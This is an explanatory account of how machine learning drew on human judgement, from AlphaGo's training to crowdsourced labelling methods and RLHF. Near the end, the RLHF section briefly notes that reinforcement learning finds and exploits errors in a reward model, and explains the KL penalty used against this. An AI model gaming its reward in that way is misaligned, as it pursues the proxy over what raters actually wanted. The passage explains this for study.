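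In each simulation, the search picks the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the move's probability from the human-trained predictor and N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. A move with a P of 0.40 that the search has tried 19 times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a P of 0.02. The players' preferences therefore matter most at the start, and the results gradually matter more as the search continues.

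Those results depend on an accurate judgement of who is ahead. Silver and colleagues first tried training the evaluator on the KGS games, using each game's winner as the target for every position in it. The evaluator memorised the winners instead of learning to judge positions, so its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones.

A game contributes around 180 positions. Each differs from the next by a single stone, and all have the same winner, so the millions of positions contained only about 160,000 separate results. A large network can learn to recognise a game and recall who won it, and adding more positions from the same games doesn't prevent this.

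DeepMind solved this by generating more than 30 million games and taking one position from each. First, it improved a copy of the move predictor by having the copy play against earlier versions of itself, until it won more than 80% of its games against the original. The human-trained predictor then played the opening moves of each new game, the program made one move at random, and the improved copy finished the game for both sides. The evaluator learned from the position just after the random move. Its error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it was no longer memorising much.

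Silver and colleagues then found that the original predictor worked better inside the search than its self-play copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. They suggest this is because humans choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best move, but they didn't test that explanation separately. The evaluator, however, did better when it was based on the self-play copy's games than when it was based on the original predictor's.

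They also removed parts of the program and measured the effect on its Elo rating, where a gap of 230 points means that the stronger side wins 79% of the time:

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete, on one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the evaluator | 2,416 |
| Without the simulated games | 2,177 |
| Without the main move predictor | 2,077 |
| Main move predictor alone, with no search | 1,517 |

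Removing the main move predictor weakened the program most, although the program still had a simpler one. The main predictor had learned from 160,000 games by players of 6 dan and above, but on its own, without a search, it played well below their level. Its rating of 1,517 falls between those of Pachi, which had reached 2 dan on KGS, and Zen, which had reached 6 dan. The complete program, running on many machines, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

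### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues used one network both to give each move a probability and to estimate who would win. The network started with random weights, and the program played against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move.

The search replaced the human expert as the source of moves to learn from. After its simulations, it gives each move a probability based on how often it tried that move. These usually favour stronger moves than the network's initial probabilities, so training shifts the network towards them. Training also shifts the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, which produces better moves for training. A collection of human games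 can't improve in this way while a network learns from it.

For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network on KGS games and tested both on games between professionals:

| Test on professional games | Human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The self-play network predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the human-trained network, but predicted the winners of their games more accurately. (One sentence in the authors' manuscript reverses the result for winners, but the results table is clear.) It also played better, overtaking the human-trained network within 24 hours of training. The 40-day network was both larger and trained for longer, so either difference could explain its slightly higher prediction rate.

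The human-trained network's error was almost as low on new KGS games (0.185) as on its training games (0.177), so it had not memorised results as AlphaGo's first evaluator had. Silver and colleagues prevented memorisation by training it to predict moves and winners together, with a hundredth of the usual weight on the winners. Human games can therefore teach a network something about who is ahead, but this one judged professional games less accurately than a network that had never seen a human play. One likely reason is that the result of a human game is a noisy label. A player who is winning at move 100 can lose because of a blunder at move 200.

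After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning method and type of network but started from human games, so this match is the closest test of whether a human start helps in the long run. The test is imperfect because Master also had hand-built features and used simulated games in its search.

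AlphaGo Zero still chose the same move as professionals about half the time, which suggests that much of what people had learned about Go was sound. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences but eventually preferred variations that professionals hadn't known, much as TD-Gammon had rejected slotting. It learned surprisingly late to handle ladders, long chases across the board that human beginners learn early.

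A more recent comparison gives a rough idea of how often a strong amateur plays the best available move. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) took middle-game positions from KGS games, left out those where the winner was already clear, and used KataGo to search each one. The human move matched KataGo's first choice 39.5% of the time. Several moves can be almost equally good, so not all the other moves were mistakes. When KataGo's own network chose without a search, it picked the same move as it did with a search only 74% of the time.

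## Task platforms and the weighing of uneven workers, 2005 to 2013

Go programmers could train their programs on millions of moves that people had played for fun. Nobody kept similar records of whether a headline was sad or a photo showed a Burmese cat, so researchers had to pay for those labels. At first they usually trained a few experts, which was slow and expensive. From 2005, task platforms let them hire thousands of strangers instead, often for a cent or less per label. These workers varied widely in skill and care, so researchers looked for ways to tell whose answers to trust, preferably without knowing the right answers first.

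The best-known platform was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in November 2005. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) describes how it worked. A customer, called a requester, split a job into short forms, set a price per form and chose how many accounts should fill in each one. Workers browsed the jobs and did as many as they liked. The requester then approved or rejected the work and could add a bonus, and Amazon handled the payments. Requesters could restrict a job to workers who had passed a short test or who had a high approval rate, the share of their past work that requesters had accepted.

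The pay was very low. Snow and colleagues offered two cents for scoring 30 pairs of words, and ten workers finished the job in under 11 minutes. Workers were paid per form, so one who guessed could earn more per hour than one who read the questions, unless the requester checked. Amazon guaranteed only that the answers to a form came from different accounts. A person who broke the rules by using several accounts could answer the same form more than once, and the requester would count those answers as independent.

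### Five language tasks for $26

Snow and colleagues chose five tasks that already had expert answers and bought ten judgements of every item, 21,690 in total, for $25.82. The table shows the correlation between the workers' average scores and the reference scores for the first two tasks and, for the other three, how often the workers' majority vote matched the experts' answer.

| Task | Ten workers combined | Experts |
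|---|---|---|
| Score 100 headlines for six emotions and for how positive they are | 0.69 | 0.60 for one expert |
| Score how similar two words are, for 30 pairs | 0.952 | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Say whether one sentence follows from another, for 800 pairs | 89.7% | agree with each other 91–96% of the time |
| Say which of two events came first, for 462 pairs | 94% | no figure for this version of the task |
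| Pick the meaning of "president" in 177 passages | 99.4% | no figure |

The headlines were the only task for which Snow and colleagues worked out how many workers it takes to match one expert. Six experts had scored the headlines, so the researchers could check how well each expert's scores correlated with the average of the other five, and then do the same for groups of workers. On average, four workers matched one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but rating how positive a headline was took five, joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short.

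In the "president" task, the workers' majority answer differed from the expert answer only once, on a passage about the Egyptian president. The experts had wrongly labelled him the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers gave the right answer.

Snow and colleagues then gave more accurate workers more weight. They measured each worker's accuracy on items with expert answers and tested the weights on other items. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.2 for a worker who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time and zero for one who guesses. A worker who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so a "yes" from that worker counts as evidence for "no". The version they used also accounted for whether a worker made more mistakes on one answer than on the other.

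Weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence pairs and 3.4 points on the ordering of events, across groups of two to ten workers. It barely improved the emotion scores. Weights are especially useful in small groups. A majority vote of two workers is no more accurate than one worker, because ties are broken at random, whereas weights settle them in favour of the better worker.

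They also trained a simple program to predict a headline's emotions from its words, using 100 headlines for training and 900 for testing. The program did slightly better when trained on one worker's score per headline (a correlation of 0.137) than on an expert's scores (0.122). With ten workers' scores per headline, the correlation rose to 0.191. All three correlations are low because the program was crude and had few headlines to learn from.

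Snow and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because everyone has biases, including experts. If one expert scores all 100 headlines, the program learns that expert's biases. With one worker's score per headline, the scores come from several people, whose biases partly cancel out.

### How workers labelled ImageNet

The largest early labelling project on Mechanical Turk was probably ImageNet, a collection of photos sorted by what they show. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes the first 3.2 million images, which covered 5,247 categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each category, the team searched the web in several languages and collected over 10,000 candidate images on average. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so workers were given sets of candidates, with a definition of the category and a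 link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. By 2010, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries had sorted more than 160 million candidates.

Asking ten people about every image would have cost too much, and most images didn't need it. Deng and colleagues instead asked at least ten workers about a small sample of images from each category. They used those votes to estimate how likely an image was to be correct after any given combination of votes. For the remaining images, they kept collecting votes until this probability passed a threshold. These are some of their estimates for two categories:

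| Votes so far | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 46% | 49% |
| 2 no | 2% | 12% |

With a threshold of 95%, for example, two "yes" votes would be enough to accept an image as a cat, but three would not be enough to accept one as a Burmese cat. More of the money therefore goes where workers disagree. However, the probabilities were apparently calculated by taking the verdict of the first ten or more workers as the truth. If most people mistake another breed for a Burmese cat, the rule will accept the wrong images with high confidence.

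To check the result, Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people look at images from 80 categories, and 99.7% were correctly labelled. Later audits of the part of ImageNet that researchers use to test image classifiers found many more problems. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that about 6% of its labels were wrong. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, found that over a fifth of its images showed objects from more than one category. Workers had only said whether a photo contained a particular object, such as a desk. They could truthfully answer yes even if most people would have called it a photo of a computer, and a classifier that answered "computer" would then be marked wrong.

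### Estimating reliability without known answers

Snow and colleagues needed expert answers to calculate their weights. Dawid and Skene had already found a method that didn't need expert answers, which they described in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They were working on medical records, where several doctors take the same patient's history and write down different things.

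Their model gives every worker a table of error rates, with one row for each true answer. One worker might say "yes" 75% of the time when the truth is yes, and 40% of the time when the truth is no. The table carries more information than a single accuracy figure. As Passonneau and Carpenter explain, a worker who says "yes" 90% of the time whatever the truth is has two identical rows, so that worker's answers don't affect the model's estimate of the truth. A worker who always gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions is as useful as a perfect one, because the model can reverse the answers. A biased worker can also be useful, since a "yes" from someone who says it only when certain is strong evidence, even if their "no" means little.

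Once the error rates are known, combining the answers is simple. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and says A, while two others are right 60% of the time and say B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds of A are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. The majority says B, but A is much more likely. It would take six of the weaker workers, all saying B, to outweigh the better one. The weights log(p/(1 − p)) do the same calculation by adding logarithms instead of multiplying odds.

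The difficulty is that finding the error rates seems to require the true answers, and finding the true answers requires the error rates. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a rough guess and alternates between the two:

1. Guess the answers from the votes. If two of three workers say A, give A a probability of 2/3.
2. Treat these probabilities as provisional answers, and estimate each worker's error rates by comparing their labels with them.
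3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an example of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that best fit the data. If the three workers in the example label many items, the algorithm's first estimates of their accuracy, based on the vote shares from step 1, are 72%, 70% and 70%. Further rounds gradually move these towards the true values of 90%, 60% and 60%.

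It may seem surprising that this is possible at all, since nobody ever tells the program a right answer. The information comes from how often the workers agree. The better worker agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, but the two weaker workers agree with each other on only 52%. For a two-way question, write a, b and c for each worker's value of 2p − 1, where p is their accuracy. If they err independently, the first two agree with probability (1 + ab)/2, and similarly for the other pairs. The agreement rates therefore give ab = 0.16, ac = 0.16 and bc = 0.04. Then

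a² = (ab × ac)/bc = 0.64

so a is 0.8 and the first worker's accuracy is 90%. The same agreement rates would also fit accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40%, with every answer reversed. To choose between the two solutions, the method has to assume that workers are usually right, or use a few known answers.

Weighting helps most when there are a few good workers among many bad ones. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a crowd in which a few workers are always right and the rest guess. By their formula, if 100 out of 10,000 workers are experts, the majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time, because the guessers sometimes favour the wrong answer by more than 100 votes. The Dawid–Skene method can identify the experts because they always agree with each other. Given enough items, its error rate falls exponentially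 as the number of experts grows.

### Difficulty, image features and comparisons

Dawid and Skene's error tables assume that all items with the same true answer are equally hard. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a number for how easy each item is. In their model, a worker with ability α labels an item with easiness β correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

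For example, a worker with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, but 62% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.25. A mistake on a hard item therefore lowers a worker's estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one. The method estimates all these numbers by the same kind of alternation as before.

Whitehill and colleagues had 20 Mechanical Turk workers judge whether smiles in 160 photos showed real enjoyment, a judgement that depends on a muscle around the eyes. Their method agreed with two certified experts on 78% of the photos, compared with 72% for a majority vote. Answering "no" every time would have scored 64%, only 8 points below the majority vote, so the task was hard.

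They also ran a simulation in which half the items were hard. Their method got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. They report that good workers outnumbered bad ones 25 to 1, but the results make sense only if the ratio was the other way round, because a majority vote among mostly good workers would have made almost no mistakes.

Unless a worker's ability is negative, the formula never puts their chance of being right below 50%, which is the value for the hardest possible item. The model therefore cannot represent a photo that fools most people. When 18 out of 20 workers agree on the wrong label, the photo looks exactly like an easy one with that label.

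Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, used the items themselves, as well as the raters' labels, as evidence of the right answers. They wanted to train a program to recognise cancer in medical images. Only a biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer, so training data often relies on the opinions of several radiologists. Earlier methods estimated the answers first and then trained a classifier on them. Raykar and colleagues did both at once. They alternated between estimating the answers and estimating each rater's accuracy, as before, but also retrained the classifier on the current answers in each round.

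The classifier in effect becomes another voter. In the example with three workers, the votes put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of A. If the classifier puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of B, based on the shape of a lump, the two cancel out and A's probability drops to 50%. The classifier can also learn from uncertain answers. An image with an 80% probability of showing cancer can count as eight copies labelled "cancer" and two labelled "harmless".

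The table shows how often each classifier would rank a randomly chosen malignant case above a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Test | Majority vote | Raykar and colleagues' method | Biopsy results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, five simulated radiologists | 88.2% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| Breast MRI, four real radiologists | 82.8% | 87.9% | 90.9% |

The simulated radiologists were designed to make independent mistakes, so the first row is close to a best case. The second is more realistic but includes only 75 lesions. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that real radiologists' labels are correlated, partly because nearly all of them recognise advanced cancer. A classifier could also make shared errors worse. If most radiologists misread lumps of a certain shape, the classifier will learn the same mistake, and its predictions will add weight to the wrong label.

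Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, applied the idea to pairwise comparisons. Their method, Crowd-BT, adds a reliability η to the Bradley–Terry model for each worker. If P is the usual Bradley–Terry probability that item i beats item j, the probability that the worker chooses i is

ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P)

A perfect worker has η = 1, which gives the ordinary model. If P is 73% and η is 0.8, the worker chooses i 64% of the time. At η = 0.5, the worker chooses i 50% of the time whatever P is, so the worker's answers don't affect the ranking. At η = 0, the model reverses the worker's answers.

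Chen and colleagues tested this on 491 documents with known reading levels from grades 1 to 12. In 12,728 comparisons, 624 workers chose which of two passages was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model lowered the result to 67.0%, probably because a 3–2 vote then counts the same as a 5–0 vote. The gain from weighting was small because most of the workers were good, with the model rating about half of them as perfect.

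A single reliability number per worker doesn't capture some habits, such as favouring items in a certain position on the screen. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) added such influences to the Bradley–Terry model.

### Screening, gold questions and repeated labels

Most requesters relied on simpler checks. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) reports that workers for SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, were chosen by their approval rate and how many tasks they had completed. An approval rate shows whether earlier requesters accepted a worker's answers, but those jobs may have been very different, and not every requester checked carefully. Some requesters also limited how much one person could do, because a few workers often did a large share of a job. Chen and colleagues allowed 40 comparisons per worker.

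Requesters can test workers on the job itself by mixing in gold questions, which are items with known answers, and dropping or downweighting workers who get too many wrong. A short test is better at screening out guessers than at separating good workers from mediocre ones. If workers must get at least eight out of ten two-choice gold questions right, a worker who guesses at random passes about 5% of the time, one who is right 60% of the time passes about 17% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time.

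A few gold questions can still be very valuable if the crowd is bad. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, workers chose the right item only a third of the time on average. When Crowd-BT's starting values treated every worker as reliable, it produced a nearly reversed ranking, with only 11% of pairs in the right order. When the starting values came from each worker's results on five gold pairs, 90% were in the right order, because those few answers were enough to identify which of the two mirror-image solutions was correct. When workers were right more than half the time on average, the gold pairs made almost no difference.

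Gold questions need someone who knows the answers, and the passage about the Egyptian president shows that experts make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues suggest that requesters without an expert can make gold questions from pairs that more than ten workers have judged and at least 90% agree on. This catches careless workers, but it also penalises anyone who is right about a pair that most people get wrong.

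Requesters also had to decide whether to buy several labels for each item or to label more items once. If workers are right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, 3,000 labels can buy any of these:

| Items | Labels per item | Correct after a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 78% |
| 600 | 5 | 84% |

A model trained on many items can average out random labelling mistakes, so more accurate labels are not always worth having fewer items. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, found that repeated labelling can be the better choice when labels are noisy, especially if the items cost money. For instance, if finding an item costs as much as five labels, the budget above buys 500 items with one label each or 375 items with three. The second option gives up a quarter of the items to raise label accuracy from 70% to 78%. They also found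 that relabelling selected items, such as those with the most uncertain labels, is generally better than relabelling every item equally.

For comparisons, spreading the labels out can work much better. Chen and colleagues simulated 4,000 judgements about 100 items by workers who were right two thirds of the time on average. The percentages are the share of pairs placed in the right order.

| Pairs and judgements | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT |
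|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, judged once | 84.9% | 95.5% |
| 400 pairs, judged 10 times | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| 200 pairs, judged 20 times | 74.5% | 79.3% |

Each item appears in 80 judgements on average in all three cases, so the model has plenty of evidence about each one. However, an item is compared with many others when there are 4,000 pairs, but with only about four when there are 200. Repeating the same comparison provides a lot of information about those two items but little about where they belong among the other 98.

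Chen and colleagues also had a program choose each pair and the worker to judge it, based on how much information the answer was expected to provide. Sometimes it was worth asking about a pair whose order was already fairly certain, because the answer showed whether the worker was reliable. On the reading-level task, this method reached 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the labelling cost.

### Where the models fail

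Estimating a worker's error rates takes many labels from that worker, and requesters often have only a few. In one data set that Li and colleagues used, 461 workers sorted tweets about the weather into five categories and gave an average of fewer than four labels each. A full table of error rates for five categories has 20 independent numbers, and four labels are far too few to estimate them.

Li and colleagues compared ten existing methods for combining workers' labels on 19 data sets, and a simple majority vote beat most of them. The best of the others was only slightly more accurate. The more complex methods were useful mainly when there were three or fewer labels per item or when many workers were unreliable, but most real projects had at least five labels per item and fairly good workers. Li and colleagues' own method beat the majority vote. It used one number per worker and never let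 a worker's weight drop below a minimum, so that worker's labels still counted after a few apparent mistakes.

Workers who are good at different things cause another problem. Gao and Zhou describe a crowd in which half the workers are right 80% of the time on one type of item and guess on the other, while the other half do the reverse. If the first type is more common, the first group looks more accurate overall. The Dawid–Skene method then gives that group more weight on every item, including those where its members are guessing. A majority vote does better because the guesses mostly cancel out, so the workers who are good at each type of item decide the answer.

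Copying does more damage, because the methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose the two workers who are right 60% of the time share their answers, or are really one person with two accounts. They always agree with each other, and each still agrees with the better worker 58% of the time. The calculation that correctly found the better worker's accuracy now gives 58% for that worker and 100% for the two copiers. A majority vote would have counted the copied answer twice, but the weighted method ignores the only good worker almost completely.

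A shared misunderstanding has the same effect without any cheating. Imagine that ten workers are looking for Burmese cats and nine believe that Siamese cats count. If a fifth of the photos show Siamese cats, those nine agree with each other on every photo, and the tenth disagrees with them on that fifth. The method will rate the nine as nearly perfect and the tenth as about 80% accurate. Gold questions can reveal the problem only if the requester thinks to include some Siamese cats and can tell the two breeds apart.

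All these methods also assume that every question has a true answer. This did not quite hold for Snow and colleagues' headlines, because there is no fact about exactly how sad a headline is, and the expert scores were the opinions of six people. For jokes, the assumption fails. If 70% of people enjoy slapstick and 30% don't, Dawid–Skene treats the majority's taste as the truth and everyone else as inaccurate workers. Someone who reliably dislikes what most people find funny can get a negative weight, so their dislike of a joke counts as evidence that it is funny. Researchers later argued over when such disagreement is error and when it reflects a real difference in values.

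## Pairwise comparisons as a reward for behaviour and text, 2017 to 2022

The workers who sorted photos for ImageNet judged pictures that already existed, and programs learned to give the same labels. Labels help less when the program has to produce something itself, such as a robot's movements or a summary. A rater can't write every good summary of an article, and hardly anyone could demonstrate the joint movements a one-legged robot needs for a backflip. But most people can see which of two attempts is better, and from 2017 researchers turned such comparisons into a reward.

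In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. AlphaGo could use the results of its games as rewards. When a task has no such results, having a person rate every attempt is usually impractical, because training can take thousands of hours of trial and error. Instead, people compare a small sample of attempts, and a reward model fitted to their choices rates the rest. Tesauro's comparison-trained program used its values only to choose among the available moves, whereas a reward model's ratings are used to train a second model, which can end up producing things unlike anything the raters saw.

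### Clips of robots and video games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without giving them the score. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The program acted in the simulation and adjusted its behaviour to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
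2. The system took pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and showed them to a rater. The rater chose the better clip, called a tie or clicked "can't tell".
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far, and the program switched to the updated rewards.

The reward model assigns a reward to each moment of a clip and adds up the rewards. Each clip's total is its strength in the Bradley–Terry model. A tie counts as half a win for each clip, and the system discards any pair that the rater couldn't compare.

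Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, so a careless click on an obvious pair doesn't distort the rewards much. The assumption is equivalent to giving every rater in Crowd-BT a reliability of 0.95 instead of estimating each one's reliability.

The system trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. To choose which clips to show raters, it drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and picked those on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

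Collecting comparisons throughout training was important. When they all came from the start of training, the reward model learned only from clumsy early behaviour and captured only part of the goal. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

The raters were mostly contractors, who were given a sentence or two about each task and told to pick the clip in which "better things happen". Before comparing Atari clips, they played the game for five minutes. Each comparison usually took three to five seconds.

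| Task | Comparisons | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eight standard robot tasks | 700 | contractors (the researchers for two tasks) |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 | contractors |
| Robot doing repeated backflips | 900 | the researchers |
| Robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | the researchers |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | about 1,300 | the researchers |

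Raters spent less than an hour on the backflip. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Raters saw less than 1% of what the programs did.

The standard tasks have a true score, so the researchers could check how much worse the programs performed when trained on human comparisons instead. On the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. The Atari results were more mixed.

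To separate raters' mistakes from the limits of the method, the researchers also trained programs on artificial comparisons that always favoured the clip with the higher true score. On most Atari games, the contractors' comparisons were about as useful as these or slightly less so, and often worked as well as a set of artificial ones 40% smaller. The researchers suggest that contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked in bursts, so that many comparisons covered the same stage of training. The worst result was on Qbert, where short clips can be hard to follow and the program trained by contractors never got past the first level.

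On Enduro, a program trained on contractors' comparisons did better than one that used the same learning algorithm with the true score. The score rewards passing other cars, which a program that starts by driving at random hardly ever manages, so it has little to learn from. Contractors also rewarded getting closer to passing. On a task with a four-legged robot, contractors' comparisons worked better than the artificial ones, apparently because contractors were asked to favour a robot that stood upright. Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human raters, so luck may explain some of these differences.

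They also found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, as Tesauro had suspected of experts. In a separate test with artificial feedback, comparisons worked much better than exact scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

### From clips to text

Three later projects applied the method to language models, which generate text. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that carries out written requests (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained a chat assistant (*Training a Helpful and Harmless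 Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

InstructGPT's training had three steps, which became the standard outline of RLHF:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, raters compare the answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. The language model writes answers to new prompts, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

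The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. For each comparison, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so σ of the gap in rewards is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer. Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and another 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a rater prefers the first. The loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20, if the rater prefers the first answer, and −log 0.18, or 1.70, if the rater prefers the second. A choice the model gave a low probability therefore changes it much more than one it gave a high probability.

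The third step needs a restraint, because the reward model has learned only from the kind of text that raters saw. Text that is very different can get a high reward by mistake, and reinforcement learning will find and exploit such errors. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r − β log(P_trained / P_start)

P_trained and P_start are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the same answer. In the larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two final models, β was 0.05 and the logarithm averaged 14, so the trained model was typically about a million times as likely as the starting model to write its summaries. For a summary of 40 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.4 per token. The penalty was 0.05 × 14, or 0.7, so this change was worth making only if it raised the reward by more than 0.7, a gap that corresponds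 to raters preferring the new summary 67% of the time. The penalty also discourages the model from always giving nearly the same answer. Bai and colleagues made the penalty 50 times weaker and thought they might not need it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the model with the highest possible total reward satisfies r = β log(P_trained / P_start) + c, where c is the same for every answer to a prompt. This expression can therefore replace r in the loss, where c cancels out.

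RLHF is still in use in 2026, although AI models now supply some of the preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers it as part of modern AI systems.

### Three ways to manage raters

The projects used similar mathematics but managed their raters very differently.

| | Reddit summaries | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale | about 30 regulars from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, plus a larger Mechanical Turk group |
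| Main screening | speed and agreement with researchers | a test of judgement and writing on sensitive topics, and agreement with researchers | quality of their conversations |
| Judgements | 64,832 comparisons | rankings of 4 to 9 answers for 33,000 prompts | about 162,000 comparisons |
| Agreement among raters | 72% | 73% | not used to select raters |
| Agreement with researchers | 73% overall | about 75% required at screening | 63% |

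Upwork is a website for hiring freelancers, and Scale and Lionbridge are companies that supply raters. The agreement figures are raw percentages for a choice between two answers, so random guessing would give 50% agreement.

In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. To avoid this, Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters to judge summaries as they themselves would. New raters were paid to practise on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The instructions listed what makes a good summary in rough order of importance, starting with whether it captures the essence of the post. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they understood from each summary alone,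 which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then marked their preference on a nine-point scale of confidence.

This supervision continued throughout the project. Raters earned an hourly wage and could ask the researchers questions in a chat room, at office hours and sometimes on video calls. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement, show raters where they differed and dismiss the weakest raters. On one set of summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the raters were probably about as consistent as the researchers who had trained them. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have come from one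 of them missing something, although people can also talk each other into the same mistake.

Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to those written by the Reddit users about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for length. The smaller model won 61% of such comparisons, while a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, won 43%. Imitation gives a model no way to tell good examples from bad ones, but training on comparisons can teach it to do better than the examples. The larger model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of similar size trained on news summaries, although the comparisons used to train it covered only summaries of Reddit posts.

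InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed, from brainstorming to questions about code. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wanted raters who would notice offensive or harmful text. In a four-part screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate requests and said which cultural groups and topics they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but made the final choice subjectively. The raters who answered a survey were mostly under 35 and mainly from the United States and Southeast Asia.

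Raters were instructed to put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned somewhat different priorities from the ones raters used to judge the result.

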